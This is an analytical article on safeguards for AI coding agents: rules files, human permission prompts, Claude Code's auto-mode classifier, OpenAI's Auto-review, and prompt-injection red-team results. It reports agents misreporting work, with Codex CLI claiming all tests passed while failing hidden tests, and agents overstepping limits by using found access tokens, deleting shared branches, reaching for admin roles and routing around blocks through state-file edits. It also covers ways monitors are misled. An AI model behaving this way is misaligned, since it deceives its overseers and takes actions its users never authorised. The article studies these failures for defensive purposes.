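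Chu selected these summaries for their false approvals, so 24 in 120 doesn't measure how often agents go wrong in general. On fresh tasks, false approvals appeared in 1.3% of gpt-oss-20b's summaries and 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's. All 24 unauthorised actions came from gpt-oss-20b, in 108 runs. Multiplying that rate by 1.3% gives about three unauthorised actions per thousand handoffs for that model. The true figure could be higher, because only summaries flagged by a simple rule-based program were read closely.

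The result is also less firm than it looks from the pooled numbers. Chu combined two sets of runs after seeing the outcomes, and in a later set the same edit reduced unauthorised actions only from 17 of 48 to 11 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 under the full history. Two much larger models also wrote a few false approvals, but none led to an unauthorised action. Nearly all of those approvals came from a single task on which gpt-oss-20b seldom acted either, so it is unclear whether larger models have the problem.

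Invented restrictions were more common than invented approvals, at 1.2% of summaries for Qwen3-8B and 2.4% for gpt-oss-20b. They can make an agent ask for permission it doesn't need. Chu suspected that a vague sentence in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval", was the cause, and replaced it with one saying that only the rules or the user's request can create such a requirement. On tasks the models had not seen before, invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries, while requests for necessary approvals hardly changed. The new sentence was true in all of Chu's tasks, but in a workplace with unwritten requirements, it might stop an agent from asking when it should.

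### A rules file with two clashing rules

Software teams put much of their prompt steering in a rules file in the project's repository (the folder that holds its code). Coding agents read this file before they start work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file on four coding agents, after registering the hypotheses and depositing the analysis code. The agents worked on small programs for payments, insurance claims, scheduling and access control. Dhuri scored the results with tests hidden from the agents, and compared the rules file with a neutral file of similar length that had no checkable rules.

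| Agent | Repositories | Hidden tests passed, no file | With the rules file | With the neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 20 | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 12 | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 11–13 | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 12 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points, while Codex CLI lost about a third of its score because two rules clashed in a way Dhuri hadn't planned. One rule required any operation that a caller might retry to have an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a program recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. The other rule was to implement exactly what each task asks and nothing more. Codex CLI added the key to operations whose tasks hadn't mentioned one, and its programs then rejected the hidden tests' requests, which contained no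 key.

Codex CLI's reading is defensible, since the file also required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. But in 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete with all tests passing, although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it wrote itself did pass, presumably because they followed the same reading. Those 11 steps come from only four repositories, where later steps inherited the first mistake. The file could not offset these failures by preventing bugs, because Dhuri found no real bugs of the kinds the study checked for, with or without it.

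Dhuri also tempted three of the agents to cross four boundaries: taking a forbidden route around a refused request, taking a destructive shortcut, following an instruction planted in project material, and using an invented software package. In each of these runs, the file included an extra rule about the boundary being tested. For the first three boundaries, Dhuri put a gate between the agent and a mock service. The gate was a simple filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests.

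Agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of 90 gated steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every one. In one attempt, OpenCode sent seven requests to a destructive route, then cited the file's rule that such a call needs a second person's confirmation. The gate had stopped the requests before the rule visibly affected what OpenCode did.

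One result suggests that the rules file changed behaviour. Without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project, and the token reached the service in all five runs. With the file, which forbade using credentials not given for the task, OpenCode tried to use such a token once in five runs, and the gate blocked it.

These numbers don't establish how well a rules file protects a boundary. Dhuri worked alone, writing the file, the tasks and the hidden tests and scoring the agents' messages, and ran only 15 sessions per condition at each boundary. A script error was a more serious problem. Dhuri meant to run the agents both with and without the gate, but at the three gated boundaries the script turned it on for every run with the rules file and every run with no file. The study therefore couldn't measure whether the file changes what agents do there when nothing else stops them.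 Only agents with the neutral file ran without the gate, and their forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The service refused three of those.

### Advice and enforcement

A rule in a prompt or a rules file is advice, because the model interprets what it requires. To enforce a rule, a program outside the model must check each tool call and be able to refuse it. Yue's instruction was advice, but if the harness itself had blocked all deletions until it received her confirmation, compaction could not have removed the restriction.

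Developers can easily mistake a written instruction for an enforced rule. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) looked at 481 public rules files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package, has an exact counterpart in Claude Code's settings, where a deny rule blocks the command. A rule against putting customer secrets in logs has no such counterpart, because something must first judge what counts as a secret. The two rules look alike in the file, and the developer gets no feedback about which one the software will enforce.

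Only about 4 to 16% of the security rules that Yan's method found had a matching built-in control, depending on how close a match Yan required. Yan left out controls that need extra code, so the other rules may still be enforceable. Dhuri cites ContextCov, which turns rules files into checks outside the model and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same rules in the prompt alone. Even when a matching control exists, someone may have to switch it on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *HarnessSecurity-Bench* that about half of the security mechanisms they confirmed in coding agents are opt-in.

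Advice is still useful alongside a gate because it can express preferences and judgements that nobody could write as a list of forbidden requests. Including what the gate will refuse in the advice can also reduce how often an agent runs into the gate. In Chen's tests, advice prevented every violation while it stayed in context. None of this evidence involves an attacker who adapts to the rule, though, and even without an attacker, the rule has to stay in context after each compaction and every model has to interpret it the same way.

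An operator can therefore sort rules by how much harm a single violation would do. For the support assistant, a rule about tone can stay in the prompt, but the harness should enforce a ceiling on refunds, since it can compare each refund with the limit. The rule against revealing one customer's details to another is harder to place. A single violation is too serious to rely on the prompt to prevent it, but a gate that checks requests one at a time would miss it.

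## Asking a person to approve each action: Claude Code's permission prompts

A gate can also be a person, as in Claude Code's Manual mode, where the harness pauses before most actions that could do damage and asks the user to approve them. Sessions normally started in this mode until August 2026, when Anthropic began moving users to auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions instead. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions start in auto mode on every plan, at least for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The manual prompts produced a large record of how people respond to repeated permission requests.

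### Which actions need approval

In Manual mode, Claude Code reads and searches project files without asking. It also runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands, such as listing a folder, without asking. It asks for approval before running other shell commands or editing files.

The prompt shows a short description and the exact command, such as "Run the test suite" and "npm test" in an example from Anthropic's documentation. The user can approve the command once, approve it and not be asked again about commands that begin the same way, switch to auto mode, or refuse.

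Choosing "don't ask again" creates an allow rule. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the rule is permanent for a shell command, while permission to edit files ends with the session. Users can also write rules by hand. Allow rules let matching actions run, ask rules force a prompt, and deny rules block the action and override the other two. The harness enforces all these rules, so they still apply after compaction.

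### Why allowing Python allows nearly everything

An allow rule for shell commands matches the text of the command, with an asterisk standing for any text. A rule that allows "npm test" followed by anything is fairly narrow. A rule that allows "python" followed by anything looks similar, and a developer tired of approving small scripts has an obvious reason to write it, but it permits nearly everything the developer's own account can do. The text after "python" can name or contain a program that deletes files, reads passwords, contacts a server or starts any other program, and the agent can write that program itself.

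A rule that lets Claude Code run any Python command without asking weakens the user's other rules. A deny rule can stop Claude Code's file tools and familiar shell commands from reading a file of secrets, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. To block the script, the user needs a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what any program can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes blanket rules for Python and similar languages as permission to run arbitrary code, and Claude Code ignores them in auto mode.

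These rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow rule by hand as of June, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for languages such as Python. The wording leaves unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let Claude Code run almost anything without approval. In the second, about half of them did, or a quarter of all users.

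Many users go further and turn off nearly all the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that asks for approval only before a few actions, such as deleting the whole home directory. The documentation recommends this mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't cause damage.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. The high rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9%. The rise could reflect less attention or a better-behaved agent. How people respond to requests they should refuse is more informative than the overall approval rate.

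Anthropic tested permission prompts on 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, in an environment built for the test, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, whereas the classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

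With this many testers, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 16%, so chance can't explain the low figure. The setting is a bigger problem. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose, and each refusal could only delay a job they were paid to finish. They knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, but they may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. It is also unclear how well they could read shell commands, because Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic, which sells the automated alternative, commissioned the study and published it to justify making that alternative the default.

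Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time, though nobody knows how much more often. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline within sessions, because it was the same early and late. But if the dangerous prompt didn't appear at a random point, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, since people who approve quickly also get through more prompts.

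### Independent evidence on approval fatigue

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants had no software background and supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

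The conditions helped participants stay alert, because eighteen prompts are too few to tire anyone much and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. But fatigue can't explain the whole gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The wording of the prompts probably matters too. Yan's prompts described consequences in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, whereas someone reading a shell command has to work out what it will do.

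Inattention seems to be common in real work too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the share who read requests carefully is probably lower than reported.

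Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much they used agents. Developers most often skipped close review for access to the internet, external services or connected tools (36%), which are also the main ways for private data to leave.

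Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, some of which describe weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review were a contributing cause in 105. In 80 reports, users had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information, for instance by naming a script without showing what it does. People mostly report things that go wrong, so these reports show how approval fails but don't measure how often it fails.

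An attacker could also exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are requests for changes rather than signs that the user saw a danger, because choosing "No, keep planning" is the usual way to make one. Even so, a user who asks for changes has normally read the plan.

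The user sees a plan before the agent edits anything. The plan is in ordinary language, so they can compare it with what they wanted, which they know better than anyone. A permission prompt interrupts them while they are doing something else, perhaps for the fiftieth time that day, and requires a decision about a technical detail that is nearly always fine. Refusing is also disruptive, since Claude Code usually stops work if the user says no without leaving a comment.

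Wu and colleagues' survey supports this. Developers' most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* similarly reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. People seem reasonably good at noticing that an agent is doing the wrong job but poor at checking a long series of small steps. Operators should therefore use a person's limited attention for a few decisions with visible consequences, such as a plan, a large payment or a public post.

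However, plan review does little against prompt injection. A plan can't include an instruction from a web page the agent hasn't opened yet, and that instruction may redirect the agent after the user approves the plan. The first option on Claude Code's plan screen normally also switches the session to auto mode, so the user may not see the later steps.

### What a single prompt leaves out

Even a reviewer who reads every word sees only the proposed action. Suppose the support assistant needs a staff member's approval to look up an order. The prompt shows the order number, but not whether it belongs to the customer who is asking or came from an instruction planted in the ticket. Claude Code's prompts have the same gap. Claude Code can read project files without asking, so planted text and private data can both be in the model's context before the reviewer sees the first prompt.

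*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer would not see anything wrong without knowing how the agent made the file.

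Hossain and colleagues tested how much context helps by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
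| Also the user's original restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The second row is closest to a Claude Code prompt, which shows the exact command. Adding the restriction and the log helped, but reviewers took about 15 seconds longer per decision, which would be hard to sustain over a hundred prompts a day. Linking the history to the action may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. Half of all requests were unsafe, so these volunteers were also far more likely to be alert than someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

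Some of the missing context isn't in the agent's history either. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands. One disputed command reads the file that configures the user's shell. This exposes passwords or access keys if the user keeps them in that file, as many developers do, and is much less risky otherwise. The article concludes that asking developers to judge security without all the relevant information is a flawed design.

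A better display can show how a file was created but not what will happen to it next, because the model chooses each tool call only after reading the result of the previous one. A staff member who lets the assistant save a list of customers to a file can check the list, but can't know whether the assistant will later attach that file to a message. If sending the message needs its own approval, the next reviewer may see little more than a file name and a recipient. If an allow rule already covers it, the assistant can send the message without asking anyone.

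## A classifier that approves each action: Claude Code's auto mode

In auto mode, a second language model, the classifier, answers Claude Code's permission prompts in place of a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers, before it became the default. A classifier doesn't tire after fifty requests, but it still decides about one action at a time and has to infer what the user would have allowed.

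Anthropic was less concerned with prompt injection than with agents that do more than their users want, and it keeps a log of such cases among its own coding agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Nobody had attacked either agent. Anthropic calls them overeager, meaning that they pursued the user's goal by means the user would not have approved. It tuned the classifier on overeager actions and honest mistakes, and expects it to block a dangerous action whatever the cause.

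### The path of an action

Claude Code puts each proposed action through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first, apart from the very broad allow rules that auto mode ignores.
2. Reading and searching files, and editing files inside the project folder, normally go ahead without review.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take over part of the job.

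Anthropic exempts project edits from the classifier because they make up most of routine coding and because developers can inspect and undo them with version control, which records every change. Edits to a few protected files still go to the classifier. Narrow allow rules also stay in force, and Anthropic warns that such a rule can let a destructive argument through without review. It offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier, adding a short wait to each one.

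The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to err on the side of blocking and outputs a single token, block or allow. If it outputs allow, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, reasons about the action at length and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slow, expensive reasoning is seldom needed.

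Both stages apply a written policy that defines the user's own environment, what to block and which exceptions apply. By default, the environment includes only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it. The block rules cover actions such as mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a live production system and sending sensitive data to outsiders. The user can lift most of these blocks with an explicit request. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but "clean up the repo" does not.

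A few rules are hard denies, which no request can lift, and the built-in one covers data exfiltration. The name is a little misleading, because the rule is written in prose and a model still has to recognise that a given upload is exfiltration. A developer who needs certainty that a command will be blocked has to write a deny rule. Users also need a deny rule to guarantee a limit they state in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier enforces these limits, but Anthropic acknowledges that compaction can remove the message, as happened to Yue's instruction about her inbox.

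When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. A false block usually leads to just one retry. After 3 consecutive blocks, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This stops an agent that keeps trying to reach the same outcome, if somebody is there to answer. In unattended runs, the original version ended the process at this limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

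Auto mode also checks incoming text. A detector called a probe scans each tool result, and if a passage looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the probe adds a warning but doesn't withhold the text. An injection then has to get past the probe, persuade the agent and produce an action that the classifier accepts. Anthropic argues that these layers compound. They do, but injections probably succeed more often than the product of the layers' miss rates, because text that convinces the agent that a step is part of the user's task is also likely to produce a step that looks like part of the task to the classifier.

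### Why the classifier doesn't see tool results

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and the project's rules file. The harness removes the agent's own prose and everything the tools returned.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user approved something earlier. It removes tool results because an attacker's text comes in through them. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for validation. The classifier can block the resulting command without reading the file, because the command would send passwords to a stranger and the user didn't ask for that.

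This is an advantage over the detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated, which had to judge text the attacker had written. An attacker can reach auto mode's classifier only through the commands of a hijacked agent, or possibly through the rules file in the project folder, which the classifier reads and a stranger may have written. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier take its settings from that folder, because a downloaded repository could then supply its own exceptions.

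The drawback is that the classifier often can't determine where something came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job on a shared computer. The agent looks up the list of jobs and proposes to cancel one by its number. The classifier receives the number but not the list, so it can't determine whose job it is or whether the agent invented the number. If it reviewed the support assistant's reply, it would receive the address and order history in the reply but not the database result that showed whose they were.

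When Anthropic included the agent's prose and the tool results in the classifier's input, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and carries the agent's own view of events. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic has since added back a few facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. These facts come from the harness, so an attacker has much less influence over them than over a web page.

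### What the second stage costs

Anthropic published its first error rates in March 2026, measured on three sets of actions. The first set was 10,000 real, harmless tool calls by its employees. The second was 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. The third was 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts, many of them disguised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Exfiltration attempts missed |
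|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 850, and the full pipeline blocks 40. The second stage can only release actions that the first has flagged. Of those, it releases about 95% of the harmless ones, 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the exfiltration attempts. It therefore distinguishes harmless actions from dangerous ones quite well, but every dangerous action it releases adds to those the first stage missed.

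Auto mode needs a low false-block rate to run for long without the user. At a rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the user would have to step in. At 0.4%, it would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions.

The support assistant in the earlier example made 10,000 tool calls in a week, ten of them harmful. At auto mode's error rates, the classifier would block about eight of the ten and let two run, and it would also block 40 harmless calls. Most blocks would still be false alarms, but the agent would handle them by retrying, without taking up a person's attention.

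The 17% is the least certain figure in the table. It represents 9 of 52 actions, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that somebody noticed, and nobody knows whether the classifier does better or worse on the rest. Anthropic calls 17% a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, and arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

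### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but accepted something the user had said as permission for it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier extended that approval to the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no wording that did more good than harm.

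A classifier can often detect danger from the command alone, but to judge consent it must compare the command with the user's request, which is often vague because people don't want to spell out every step. A request to tidy a project authorises some deletions, so a classifier that reads every request narrowly will block steps the user expected. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a short account of the safety company's tests for Anthropic, lists what counts as user authorisation among the problems that developers of such monitors still face, particularly in tasks that run for hours or days.

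Exfiltration is easier to detect, which may explain the lower miss rate of 5.7%. Users seldom ask for anything that resembles sending passwords to a stranger, so the classifier has less to mistake for consent. The synthetic examples may also be more blatant than real ones.

### Later results

Auto mode's best-known result comes from the tester study that Anthropic published in August. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that had appeared in testers' permission prompts. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 commands it allowed, so a second check by them would have caught about one in twenty of the classifier's misses. But because all the commands were clearly dangerous, the study measures how well the classifier recognises danger and doesn't address the harder question of consent.

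Apollo Research's tests came closer to that. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic hadn't been given. On the attacks Anthropic hadn't been given, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

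The improvement on unseen attacks suggests that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was shown. But the 7% rate was measured on a fixed collection of attacks, and an attacker who revised each attempt against the new classifier could well succeed more often. Apollo's published account contains no figures of its own.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June in which users approved actions manually with sessions in auto mode. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. If so, the classifier's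 effect is smaller than the gap between those rates.

Three incidents inside Anthropic show the kind of action it stops:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of GPUs' worth of training jobs.
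- An agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data reached for a role with full administrative control.

All three are cases of overeagerness. But the first would have put internal data on a public site, much the same effect as a successful injection, and the classifier didn't have to determine why the agent was doing it.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox. In its usual setting, it can read files, edit files in chosen folders and run local commands without network access. It has to request approval for anything else. According to OpenAI, the request goes to the user by default, but in Auto-review mode it goes to a second Codex agent.

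*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped and asked after the other three.

The two designs differ mainly in which actions skip review and what the reviewer is allowed to read. Most of the right-hand column comes from *Auto-review*, a page in OpenAI's Codex documentation.

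| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, project edits, commands under narrow allow rules | Whatever the sandbox permits |
| Reviewer reads tool results | No | Yes, and it can run read-only checks |
| Reviewer reads the agent's messages | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Limit on refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in total, then the user decides | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, then the turn ends |

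A reviewer that reads tool results can look up who owns a job before approving its cancellation, but it also reads anything an attacker has planted in those results. OpenAI's own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this class of system to ever provide firm guarantees.

In April, Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection attempts aimed at running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to the injection test, the refusal rate fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI considers most of those misses too minor to matter. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, but this is a weaker test of false blocks than it seems because users approve nearly everything.

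### What zero successes in 720 attempts establishes

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack both products as they stood in July 2026. Trajectory Labs built 72 injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times per model. In a real setting, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

| | With auto mode or Auto-review | With safeguards off |
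|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% (0 of 720 for each) | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Without any safeguards (right-hand column), the Claude models already resisted all but about one attack in a thousand, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The result is therefore strong evidence of the models' own resistance, but we can learn very little from it about the classifier. The comparison does measure the safeguards for Codex, where auto-review and the sandbox together stopped more than two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without them.

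If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten runs of one scenario are largely repetitions of the same test. Repetition helps detect attacks that work only some of the time, since an attack that succeeds half the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten runs. It provides no evidence about kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios leave out.

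In the extreme case, an attack either always works in a given situation or never does. The ten runs of each scenario then count as one, and 72 scenarios without a successful attack put the bound at about 4%. If attacks worked in 4% of situations, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that none of the 72 was among them. The right bound is between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the runs of one scenario vary. Testing three models doesn't narrow this range much, because they all face the same scenarios.

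Both bounds also depend on real attacks resembling the tested ones. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and used them unchanged on the newer models. Shade, the adaptive attacker, got past Fable 5 and Opus 5 in some coding scenarios even with Anthropic's probes running. Those tests didn't include the auto mode classifier, which might have stopped many of the resulting actions. Nobody has published a result for Shade against the whole system.

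The comparison between the companies may be out of date as well. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change them. Both products also ran with a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer versions. The study ran Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, on 244 injection cases from AgentDojo. Every out-of-scope action in the study came from a harmless request and none from an injection, so the study couldn't measure how many hijacked actions a reviewer would miss. Claude Code's classifier blocked about 12% of the authorised actions in these tasks, and Codex's reviewer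 blocked 0.7%. The 12% is far above the 0.4% that Anthropic measured on its employees' work, which suggests that the false-block rate depends heavily on the task.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

The least favourable results for auto mode come from requests that involve no attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but did not specify exactly what the agent was allowed to act on. For example, a user might ask it to delete stale experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files, although the reference answer allows it to delete only the user's own.

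The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the reference answer. Part of the reason is that project edits are exempt from the classifier, and 36.8% of the actions were such edits. In the file-cleanup tasks, where 92.9% of out-of-scope actions went through, the agent often found that the expected command was missing and instead edited the file that recorded the system's state. Such an edit can have the same effect as a command. Version control can restore the file, but not anything another program has deleted because of the edit.

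The exemption explains only some of the misses. The classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

As Ji and colleagues say, these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They designed every request to be ambiguous, whereas ordinary work usually doesn't place a tempting wrong target beside the right one. The 81.0% applies to requests that leave the limit unstated, and doesn't measure how common those requests are.

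It is also debatable how many of these misses are the classifier's fault. Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks and found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or the tool results. A careful reviewer who did not know those rules would have approved many of them too. But Anthropic's policy treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, and one of its examples is an agent that wrongly cancelled the job with the most similar name. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions even without knowing the rules. It would then have blocked many permitted actions as well, because it could not tell them apart.

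Yang and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence stating the limits, such as the owner and the component, to each request. They then had each product judge the recorded actions again.

| | Out-of-scope actions missed, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
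| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three products, which is unusual because most adjustments to a classifier reduce one kind but increase the other. The exact numbers for Claude Code are uncertain because they come from 24 out-of-scope actions, and three rounds of judging those actions under the original requests produced 13, 10 and 16 misses.

Using a stronger reviewing model did not make up for the missing sentence. Codex and Qwen Code had slightly more misses with a stronger model. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused all 197 requests for second-stage reasoning, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False blocks in the injection tasks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

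With the limits stated, Yang and colleagues could also measure the effect of hiding tool results. They tested ten model settings in a common procedure based on Qwen Code's reviewer, which, like Anthropic's classifier, normally reads no tool results. The models missed 60% of the out-of-scope job cancellations when they could read only the job's number, and 4% when they could also read the earlier lookups. For tasks like these, hiding tool results to protect against planted text, as Anthropic does, makes a reviewer miss many more out-of-scope actions. The study put no planted text into the reviewers' input, so it didn't measure how much protection would be lost by letting them read tool results.

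Another weakness of Codex was that its reviewer could approve an action it had rated as poorly authorised by the user if it rated the risk as only moderate. In one run, it did this for 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised.

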